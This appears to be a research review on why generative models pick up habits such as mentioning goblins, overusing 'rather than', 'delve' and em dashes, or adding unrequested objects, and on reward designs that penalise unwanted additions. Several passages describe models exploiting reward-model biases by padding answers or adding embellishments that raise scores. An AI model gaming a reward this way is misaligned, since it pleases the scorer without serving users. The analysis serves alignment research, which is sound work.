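A developer who wants a model to stop adding flowers to pictures of mugs needs to know why it adds them. Changing the reward should help if the reward model scores pictures higher for having flowers, but it may make little difference if the generator learned to add them from its training pictures.

### What a causal claim needs

A strong case that a reward caused a habit has four parts:

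1. The scorer gives higher scores to outputs with the feature than to matched outputs without it.
2. The feature becomes more common during optimisation against that scorer.
3. The feature doesn't become more common in an otherwise identical training run without the reward.
4. Nothing else that changed at the same time can explain the habit.

Retraining the model without the reward is the most informative test, because it shows what would have happened anyway, but it is also the most expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test using reward models that differed only in their bias towards formatting. Formatting also increased under the unbiased reward model, so the bias explained only part of the increase.

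Minimal pairs, which are outputs that differ only in the trait being tested, can miss a real cause. In Soubki and colleagues' toy policy, a trait spread even though the reward did not favour it, so minimal pairs would have shown no difference in reward. A negative result therefore rules out only a direct reward for the trait.

### Other causes of the same habit

A model may pick up a habit from its pretraining text. Boggia (2026) suggests in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that models learned phrases such as "We do not sell products. We build experiences" partly from advertising and motivational posts, and partly from raters who reward confident phrasing. Boggia compared human writing only with that of finished Claude models, and acknowledges that this can't settle the cause. Counting the phrases in a base model's output would help by showing how often pretraining alone produces them.

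Fine-tuning examples can also cause a habit, so a difference between a base model and a finished chatbot may come from the examples, the reward or both. Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after the reward stage separates the two effects. But earlier models may have written the examples, so a habit one model learned from its reward can pass to the next model through its fine-tuning examples.

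A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, can also cause a habit. Running the same model without the prompt tests whether it did. Adding an instruction against the habit is less informative, because an instruction can suppress a habit whatever caused it. Boggia, for example, found that a single line cut emphatic corrections in Italian by between half and almost three quarters.

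Some image services use a language model to expand a short request before passing it to the generator. A user types "a white mug", and the generator receives "a white mug of steaming coffee on a rustic table with wildflowers". The flowers were in the generator's prompt, so its own reward may have had nothing to do with them. To check, a developer can read the expanded request or send the original straight to the generator.

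Coding agents can make extra changes because of how a developer has organised the agents' work. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer agent comments on a proposed change, a critic agent checks the comments, and the main agent then edits the code. One task was to add an option to the part of Astropy, an astronomy library, that writes tables as text. Working alone, the main agent produced a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests.

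With the review loop, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the `read()` function separately, and the critic did not reject the question. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed the tests. Qiu and Gill judged that the issue required neither change. They used the same model with and without the loop, so a difference in training can't explain the extra lines.

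Agents often produce different patches from one run to the next, so this single pair of runs only illustrates how a loop can expand a patch. In another example, the loop led to a patch of about 20 lines that passed, while the agent alone wrote 45 lines and failed. Across 500 issues, the loop raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 75.2%.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit back through several stages of training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and asked colleagues who were looking into the complaints to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

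With GPT-5.4, the company saw a bigger rise and found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

Nerdy's system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which might have been enough to produce some mentions of goblins. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

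This is good evidence that the reward favoured outputs with creature words, but the outputs differed in more than those words. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Scoring the same answer with "goblin" replaced by "bug" would be a cleaner test. OpenAI also didn't publish the size of the score differences.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI counted creature words during training with and without the prompt and found that both counts rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions tripled with the prompt, they roughly tripled without it too, from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses. This is plausible, since the same model produces both kinds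 of response. But a cause that affected every response, such as another reward or a new set of examples, could also have raised both counts by the same proportion.

OpenAI also describes how such a habit can sustain itself. Some rewarded outputs that mention goblins become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns from them to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

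OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

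The investigation shows that the reward tended to favour outputs with the habit and that the habit grew during training. It doesn't include a training run without the reward, which is also missing from OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o. The later changes can't replace that run:

- Retiring the personality reduced goblins in GPT-5.4, but this took away the system prompt, not the effects of earlier training.
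- GPT-5.5's rise shows that goblins can spread without the Nerdy prompt in use, but it doesn't separate the reward from the examples, since its training began before OpenAI had traced the problem to either.
- If later models stop mentioning goblins, either the new reward or the filtered examples could be responsible.

It makes sense for a company to apply every remedy at once if it wants its model to stop mentioning goblins. To learn how much each one contributes, it could train four copies of a small model, one with both the reward and the creature examples, two with only one of them, and one with neither. The Nerdy reward is still the most likely origin, because it directly favoured creature words and the habit was so concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

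### "Rather than" in English

The evidence on "rather than" is broader but less direct. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrase's rate in research papers on language processing rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two of the researchers also labelled individual uses without knowing the year. They found 1.6% and 0% of the 2019 uses annoying, compared with 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses, but they seldom agreed on which ones.

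Preference training might reward the phrase "rather than" if raters tend to prefer answers that contain it. One study checked for this in four public preference datasets, adjusting for answer length. In the two datasets with human raters, answers with the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being preferred. In the two with judge models, the odds were 9% higher and 1% lower. These are correlations, and answers with the phrase may also have been more careful in other ways.

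They then tested four Skywork reward models on 424 sentences from research papers. Each sentence had three versions: the original, one without the "rather than" clause, and one that replaced it with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. For example, "We use a small model rather than a large one" might become "We use a small model" or "We use a small model on a single machine".

All four reward models scored the original above the shortened version, by 0.83 to 2.46 points on average. Much of that gain came from the extra text, since the originals beat the versions with a replacement clause by only 0.26 to 1.13 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these smaller gaps correspond to a 56% to 76% chance that the original is preferred. The reward models may still have been responding to the clause's content, because each original had only one replacement. For three of the four models,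 the clause raised the score more in sentences that had annoyed one of the researchers.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions, using UltraFeedback, one of the preference datasets. It contains answers that models wrote after receiving a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest. The odds of using "rather than" were 15% higher with the honesty instruction than with the helpfulness instruction, and the odds of using "not X but Y" were 34% higher. An instruction to state a confidence level did not raise the odds of either phrase. They suggest that naming a stronger claim and then rejecting it is an easy way to sound honest.

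Because the instructions were random, this is good evidence that an instruction can cause the phrase, at least in the 2023 models that wrote the answers. But the instruction was in a system prompt, which is one of the rival causes, and nobody has yet shown that rewarding honesty during training has the same effect.

The most direct test of the effect of training compared three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published its preference data. Each model wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of real papers. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words. The GPT models worked from a larger set of abstracts than the others.

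| Writer | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |

The phrase was no more common in the finished Tülu 3 than after supervised fine-tuning. It appeared only about 20 to 30 times per checkpoint, so a small change in either direction could be due to chance, but nothing suggests a rise towards the rates of the recent commercial models.

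### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

*Bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") has a similar reputation among Chinese readers. In *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese requests and used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing. The human texts were responses to different requests, so the comparison is approximate.

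The researchers also asked whether each use was needed, with a decision tree that starts by looking for errors. A use is defective if it conflicts with the facts, attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or rejects X in a way that misleads the reader. If it has none of these faults, an annotator asks three questions in order:

1. Does Y really replace X, so that the two form a contrast?
2. Does something in the context give a reason to reject X?
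3. Does the correction add something that the conversation hasn't already settled?

The use is substantive if the answer to all three questions is yes, and optional otherwise. Suppose a model says the cause of a slow computer is "not the processor, but the disk". Mentioning the processor is substantive if the user has just replaced it and seen no improvement. It is optional if nobody had mentioned the processor, or if the answer has already ruled it out.

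Of 307 uses by the models, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% optional and 1.3% defective. About half of the optional uses were corrections that the context didn't call for, and the rest were corrections that repeated a settled point. The human texts had only 33 uses, of which 33.3% were optional.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses, and people reviewed the labels. Two people who labelled the same 100 cases agreed on 77. The paper gives their agreement beyond chance as 0.077 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That would mean almost none, but the paper describes it as moderate. The 0.077 may be a mistake, because 77% agreement would give roughly 0.55 if their labels were split about as evenly as the full set. Either way, the 52.8% is an estimate that depends partly on the annotator's judgement.

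Peng and colleagues next tested whether reward models favour the construction. They gave five models the original answers and versions with the order reversed to "Y, not X". Excluding ties, three models chose the original order in 68–77% of comparisons where the correction was optional. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. Both versions contain a contrast, so the test doesn't show whether the models favour making a contrast at all, only which phrasing they prefer.

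Two judge models also compared the originals with versions that kept only Y. When the context gave no reason to reject X, Claude Sonnet 5.5's preference for the originals averaged 0.63 and GPT-6.1 Sol's averaged 0.52 (0.5 is a tie). Each judge favoured the construction about as much when it was unnecessary as when it was needed, so a reward from either would do little to teach a model when to leave out the rejection of X.

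Finally, the researchers followed 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The construction became more common at all seven steps between checkpoints, including both DPO steps, but the increases were small. For Tülu 3, DPO added 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters, or one more use in about 65,000 characters. The increase during the OLMo family's supervised fine-tuning became a decrease when the researchers excluded answers that had been cut off.

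The public preference data doesn't explain even these increases. Among the roughly 272,000 pairs in Tülu 3's data, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction. OLMo 2's data, which shares most of Tülu 3's requests, had a somewhat larger gap. Neither dataset showed a clear preference after the researchers adjusted for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text.

### Why low rates in open models complicate the story

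The open models don't fit well with a simple explanation of these findings, in which raters like contrast phrases, reward models learn the preference and training amplifies it. Most of the Mandarin checkpoints used the construction less than the human texts did. Tülu 3 used "rather than" no more often after preference training, even though its own preference data slightly favoured the phrase.

The preference may have been too weak for a single round of DPO to turn it into a visible habit, since odds 9% higher correspond to a 52% chance of winning. Commercial developers may train for longer, or with rewards that score the phrase more highly. Zamaraeva and colleagues think the cause lies in the companies' own preference data and training objectives, which outsiders can't examine.

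Tülu 3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and both used "rather than" about as often as the 2019 authors did when writing from 2019 abstracts. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on human preferences, so such training evidently doesn't always produce the habit. Newer models may have different rewards, but they may also have learned from more AI-written examples and web pages, and comparing them with older models can't show which of these changes mattered.

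Peng and colleagues propose a better test. Researchers would start from one fine-tuned model, edit the contrast phrases in its preference pairs, and train several copies on the edited and unedited pairs. This would show whether the phrases in the preference data cause the habit. If the copies still used the phrases rarely, researchers would have to look for the cause in other parts of training.

### "Delve" and other overused words

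Researchers have studied overused words more than overused phrases. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The words were far rarer in other research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing. This counts against pretraining text as the cause, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained the model on.

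They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share an architecture. The chat version predicted AI-written abstracts much better, with an average uncertainty per word of 0.89, compared with 1.63 for the base version. The gap was smaller for human-written abstracts, at 1.05 for the chat version and 1.62 for the base version. This suggests that something after pretraining caused the difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning examples from that of human feedback, and the abstracts may have been predictable for reasons other than the 21 words. A small test with human raters was inconclusive, partly because the raters seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence.

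In a larger test, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4 uses per million words in the base version to 125 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. The increase for "nuanced" is less reliable because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample.

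They then made 30 pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of similar length, one with many of the words that had become more common and one with few. They left out the best-known "AI words" so that people wouldn't recognise them. To imitate the workforce that often rates answers for AI companies, they recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. After removing careless responses, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4% of these were for the abstract with more of the words.

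Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, which is true if all 4,039 choices are independent. But each person judged up to 20 pairs, and each pair received about 135 choices. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested whether the preference differed from 0% rather than from 50%. The model's published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance could easily produce that gap.

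Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the habit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would raise the odds of the word-heavy version over the other by a factor of about 2.6. But "underscore" became 29 times as common, and the credit for any one word must be smaller than the credit for a whole abstract full of them. Stronger optimisation or repeated rounds could explain the difference, but so could fine-tuning examples that already contained the words.

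"Nuanced" fits the explanation especially badly. It had the largest increase of any word, but people chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". By 2025, people may have learned to associate the word with AI, in which case earlier raters might have liked it more.

There is also evidence that the habit can exist before any human feedback. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measured 24 features of style in 13 models. "Delve into" was most frequent in the output of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, where it appeared about 178 times as often as in the comparison text. That ratio is rough because the phrase appeared fewer than 20 times in the comparison text. The base model's frequent use of the phrase may be due to pretraining data that included web pages written by earlier chatbots. If so, human feedback could have started the habit in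 one model and pretraining could have passed it to another.

### Em dashes

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) suggests that models' use of em dashes begins in pretraining. Much of the web text that models learn from uses Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text with ordinary symbols. Hyphens often separate parts of a Markdown document. Freeburg argues that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes and that later training strengthens or weakens the tendency. If a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and lists but may keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

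To test this, Freeburg asked models for essays with no restrictions, with a ban on Markdown, and with a ban on both Markdown and em dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | No restrictions | No Markdown | No Markdown or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

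The large differences in em dash use between models suggest that training after pretraining matters, but the companies' models differ in many other ways. The only comparison within one model suggests that tuning did not amplify em dash use. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruction-tuned version used none in 9,241. The explanation is also hard to disprove, as Freeburg acknowledges, because amplification would account for a high rate and suppression for a low one.

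Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. If that is right, some of the em dashes were deliberate and not a side effect of the reward.

Juzek and Ward at least tested whether people prefer text with the overused words. Freeburg didn't test raters, reward models or preference data, so there is even less evidence that a reward caused the em dashes. An easy first test would be to replace the em dashes in a set of answers with commas or full stops and see whether reward models' scores fall.

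Mahapatra, however, reports that models use on average only 18.4% as many em dashes as the comparison text. This is partly because four of the 13 models tested were Llama models, a family in which Freeburg also found almost no em dashes. The average is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Mahapatra didn't test.

But the two studies also disagree about models they both tested. Mahapatra's highest figure was for GPT-4o mini, at 129% of the rate in The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Taken at face value, that is about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 tokens. Freeburg counted 4.2 per 1,000 words from GPT-4o mini and 7.5 from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Mahapatra also tested. Tokens are a little shorter than words, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Both studies asked for essays or similar explanatory writing, so the gap seems more likely to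 come from how they counted than from how the models behaved.

Estimates of how often people use em dashes also differ. Freeburg's average from eight published essays was 3.2 per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.3 to 17.1, while The Pile's rate was about 0.4 per 1,000 tokens. A model that used 2 per 1,000 words would therefore be below the essay average but well above the rate in The Pile.

Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning and human feedback don't cause the distinctive style of AI writing, because four pairs of base and tuned models showed no statistically significant difference. That test averaged all 24 features, so it can't show whether tuning affects em dashes in particular. It was also too weak to detect large changes. In one pair, the average rose from 8 times the comparison rate to 105 times, but the increase wasn't statistically significant because the features varied so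 much.

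## Can a reward be made to charge for unrequested additions?

The simplest remedy for unrequested content would be to take points off for it, for example by subtracting a little for each object in a picture that the request doesn't mention. But this would penalise welcome additions as much as unwelcome ones. Someone who asks for a "cat in red moccasins" has left the setting open, and training with this penalty could produce a cat on a blank background.

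Penalties on size cause similar problems. Fein and colleagues found that reward models corrected for length sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting for length can shift optimisation to other features. In code, Zhan and colleagues found that pass rates were lower when they penalised the size of edits than when they rewarded precise edits. A better penalty would apply only to additions the user doesn't want, so the scorer needs some evidence of what the user wants. For images, researchers have looked for this evidence in the wording of the request, while for text they have used a rubric that lists what a good answer needs.

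### Why checking for requested content can add objects

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a faithfulness reward in *Arena-T2I Hard*. The reward is the share of yes-or-no questions about requested content that a picture passes. Some questions depend on others. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the question of whether the cat is red automatically counts as a no if there is no cat. The instructions for writing the questions forbid any about things the request neither mentions nor implies, so adding a dog beside the chair doesn't lower the reward.

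The researchers trained FLUX.1 Dev with this faithfulness reward, with PickScore, and with both. Training with the faithfulness reward alone lowered the PickScore result by 2.5%, and training with PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%. Training with both raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. People also voted on pictures from another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and preferred the version trained with both rewards to the generator before reward training 55.9% of the time, and to the version trained with PickScore alone 56.2% of the time.

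For their baseline, Ban and colleagues, who sorted image requests into strict, neutral and open ones, trained the newer generator FLUX.2 Dev with the same pair of rewards. One request asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea, but the trained model also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects can make a requested concept easier to recognise. When a judge model is asked whether toys are visible, its output may be "no" for a wisp of steam and "yes" for a wooden horse. Additions can therefore raise a faithfulness score as well as go unpenalised, even if faithfulness is the only reward. But the horse is one example, and the preference reward may have contributed to it. When the researchers trained on faithfulness alone, the pictures they show instead lost detail and some of the style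 and scenery that users had requested.

### Charging only when the request is strict

Ban and colleagues added a third reward, which they call a constraint reward, to the preference and faithfulness rewards. A language model first labelled the 10,000 training requests by how much freedom they leave:

| Label | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,140 | A pixel-art trading spaceship seen from above, with no background |
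| Neutral | 4,443 | Seattle in the style of the illustrator Richard Scarry, with the Space Needle, a ferry and Pike Place Market |
| Open | 2,405 | A cat in red moccasins |

The labelling failed for the other 12. For each strict request, the language model wrote questions about everything the request rules out and about the background and style. It always added a general question about whether the picture is free of prominent unrequested objects, scenery or decoration. The constraint reward is the share of these questions that the picture passes. It counts only for strict requests, so a hot-air balloon over Seattle does not lower the reward.

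Even for strict requests, the penalty for unrequested additions can be small. In one published example, a request for a round logo with no background led to five questions. Two check for requested features, the channel's name and the round shape. Whether the logo contained one unrequested coffee cup or ten, it would fail only the general question, and its constraint score would fall from 1 to 0.8.

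The penalty also depends on the labels. The researchers agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a request was strict, but a program that never chose "strict" would have agreed with them 69.5% of the time. Of the 120 requests in their check that the language model labelled strict, the researchers considered 12 neutral and 8 open, so the reward would wrongly penalise additions to about one strict-labelled request in six. It would also miss 22 of the 122 requests that the researchers considered strict.

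### Cancelling credit for known faults

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures of the best model trained with all three rewards and found two recurring faults. One was unrequested, garbled lettering, such as strings of nonsense on a napkin. The other was a drift towards photorealism, as when a request for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow produced something closer to a photograph.

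Each fault has its own detector. For lettering, the judge model checks a single picture for garbled or needlessly repeated text. For photorealism, it compares the picture with one that the untrained generator made for the same request, because it is hard to tell from one picture how much realism is too much. The photorealism detector applies only when the request calls for a non-photographic style.

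The detectors act as a veto on the preference score. The training program first puts each reward on a common scale, where 0 is the average for the current batch of pictures and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If *z* is a picture's preference score on this scale, the veto replaces it with

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

where *v* is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The total reward is this score plus the faithfulness score, and for strict requests the constraint score as well. Suppose three pictures for a neutral request all have a faithfulness score of 0.5:

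| Picture | Preference score | After the veto | Total without the veto | Total with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, with garbled lettering | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Plainer, with no lettering | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dull, with garbled lettering | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The veto moves the plainer picture into first place. It doesn't change the dull picture's score, which had no positive credit to lose. Because the veto only removes positive credit and adds no penalty for the fault, an attractive picture with garbled lettering still counts as average on preference and can outrank a clean picture whose preference score is below average.

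An alternative is to add the detectors' outputs to the total reward as another score. Hong and colleagues used their artefact scorer this way, alongside other rewards. Ban and colleagues object that this method rewards every picture without the fault, so a policy can raise its reward just by satisfying the detector.

Putting the verdicts on the same scale as the other rewards could make this worse. If 5% of the pictures in a batch have garbled lettering, each faulty picture gets −4.4 and each clean one gets 0.2, so a rare fault would outweigh almost everything else about a picture.

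### What the image experiments found

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained model's pictures with those of the untrained FLUX.2 Dev for 1,000 requests from Arena users, and GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons. The researchers trained most versions twice, once with a preference reward based on Arena votes and once with PickScore. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won. Faithfulness-only training uses neither preference reward, so its figures come from a single run.

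| Rewards used in training | Arena votes, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena votes, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| The same, plus the constraint on every request | 60.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| The same, plus the constraint on strict requests only | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
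| All three, with detector verdicts added as a score | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| All three, with detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |

Models trained only on preferences were, at best, roughly level with the untrained generator, and their pictures followed requests less closely as training went on. The researchers describe the version trained on Arena votes as drifting towards generic embellishment.

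Applying the constraint to every request helped little. Compared with using preference and faithfulness alone, it raised the win rate by 1.6 points in one column, left it almost unchanged in another, and lowered it by 5.7 and 3.8 points in the two PickScore columns. In one example, it removed unwanted decoration but also turned a harmless background plain white.

Applying the constraint only to strict requests gave better results in all four columns than applying it to every request. With the Arena reward and the Gemini judge, the win rates were 64.2% and 60.5% respectively.

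The benefit over having no constraint is less certain. For the two preference rewards, it was 5.3 and 0.4 points according to Gemini, but 0.4 and 7.4 points according to GPT-5.4, so the judges disagreed about which reward the constraint helped. On 791 requests from an outside benchmark, the win rate was 55.6% with no constraint. Applying the constraint to every request lowered it to 49.9%, while applying it only to strict requests raised it to 56.3%, a much smaller change.

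Results from a second generator, Ideogram 4, are more encouraging. All of its training runs included an extra reward for accurate lettering, because training had damaged that ability. Adding the constraint on strict requests raised the win rate by 1.3 to 15.2 points in all four combinations of preference reward and judge.

For FLUX.2 Dev, with the Arena reward and the Gemini judge, the veto gave a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when the detector verdicts were added as a score. But the veto did not improve on using no detectors, which gave 64.2%. It may still have reduced lettering faults, since clean lettering accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins and only 3% of the wins without the veto.

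The models with and without the veto also often failed on different requests. The model with the veto clearly lost to the untrained generator on 234 requests and the model without it on 204, but only 92 of these were the same. Ban and colleagues therefore merged the models by averaging the changes that training had made to each. The merged model did best. Gemini judged it the winner in 66.0% of comparisons with the Arena reward and 62.6% with PickScore, which is 7.1 and 4.9 points more than with preference and faithfulness alone. In the text, Ban and colleagues attribute those gains to the constraint on strict requests, but their table shows gains of 5.3 and 0.4 points from that step.

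Arena's visitors also voted on some of the models in blind comparisons. FLUX.2 Dev scored 1,133 before training, 1,190 after training with the constraint on strict requests, and 1,202 after merging. On the usual rating scale, the total gain of 69 points gives the final model about a 60% chance of winning a vote against the original. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which gives it a 53% chance against its original version. That gain put it ahead of every other open model on the site in early September 2026.

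These votes are good evidence that people prefer the pictures made with the whole recipe. They don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because every trained model that Arena tested had used it. The preference reward was also trained on earlier votes from the same site, so an improvement there is less surprising than it would be elsewhere.

These win rates don't measure additions. A model can win because its pictures have fewer stray objects, but also because they have better light or include more of what the user requested. The judge's instructions include creativity and level of detail as criteria, so it may have rewarded some additions.

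The researchers also had a language model expand every test request before the generators received it. The official FLUX.2 instructions for that model are to add textures, lighting and surroundings, and to supply wording for objects such as signs and labels. A request for a plain mug could therefore contain unrequested details before it reached the generator. The trained and untrained models got the same expanded requests, so the comparison between them is fair, but the results provide little evidence about short requests sent straight to the generator.

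Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. Their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test requests but not the variation between training runs, which could account for some of the smaller differences. Repeating the main runs would help, as would having people count unrequested objects in the pictures, separately for strict and open requests.

### Rewarding the share of an answer that was needed

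For written answers, Ryu and colleagues charge for additions sentence by sentence. The standard rubric reward measures only recall, so they added a measure of precision:

$$\mathrm{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\,C_i$$

Here *n* is the number of sentences, *N* is 1 if a sentence is necessary and 0 if not, and *C* is 1 if it is factually correct and 0 if not.

To decide whether a sentence is necessary, a judge model matches the answer's sentences to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences all say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, each gets a third of a point. The judge then sets a minimum score for that answer, and sentences that score lower count as unnecessary. The method ignores greetings and headings, so it does not penalise unwanted ones.

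The reward combines precision and recall in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\mathrm{Prec}\times\mathrm{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Prec}+\mathrm{Rec}}$$

This β gives recall more weight than precision when it is above 1 and less when it is below 1. It is unrelated to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Suppose again that a rubric lists five facts about the Eiffel Tower. The four-sentence answer gives four of them, and the 14-sentence answer gives all five. The standard reward is 0.8 for the short answer and 1.0 for the long one. With β at 1, the short answer has perfect precision and scores 0.89, while the long one has a precision of 0.36 and scores 0.53.

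A simple average of precision and recall would also score the short answer higher here, but it penalises omissions too little. An answer with one correct sentence, giving one of the five facts, would have an average of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of only 0.33. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model with the simple average, it covered 26.2% of the rubric, compared with 32.5% for the harmonic mean.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then measured coverage and precision on new questions. In a separate test, it compared each model's answers with the base model's without seeing the rubric.

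| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Length relative to base model | Preferred to base model | Preferred on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – | – |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Absence-based criteria with more weight | 36.4% | 24.2% | 3.7 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
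| Judge's preference for the whole answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Precision and recall, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The precision reward kept most of the gain in coverage while avoiding most of the extra length. With β at 1.25, coverage was 35.8%, within a tenth of a point of the standard reward's, and precision was 49.0%. Raising β to 2 lowered both.

The benefit was smaller on science questions, where the standard reward had caused less padding. GPT-5.4 preferred the precision-trained model to the base model 61.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the model trained with the standard reward.

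A simpler reward did almost as well on preference. A judge compared each answer with the base model's, considering coverage, correctness and whether every part was needed. Training on these verdicts gave a 65.4% preference rate, but rubric coverage rose by only about 5 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking a judge to consider padding at all, while the sentence-by-sentence calculation helps the model keep useful content.

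### Why giving absence-based criteria more weight barely helped

Mahmoud and colleagues found that presence-based criteria carry about 90% of the weight in these rubrics. Ryu and colleagues had the judge raise the weights of the absence-based criteria, if necessary to several times the highest weight in the rubric, but the answers stayed almost as long and precision fell slightly.

This is probably because most absence-based criteria prohibit something specific. A rubric for a question about painkillers might list five wanted facts and one rule against recommending more than the daily maximum, each worth 1 point. A padded answer that gives all five facts and obeys the rule gets full marks. A concise answer that gives four facts and obeys the rule gets 5 out of 6. If the rule's weight rises from 1 to 5, the concise answer gets 9 out of 10, but the padded one still scores higher. GRPO rescales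 the scores within each group, so narrowing the gap makes little difference.

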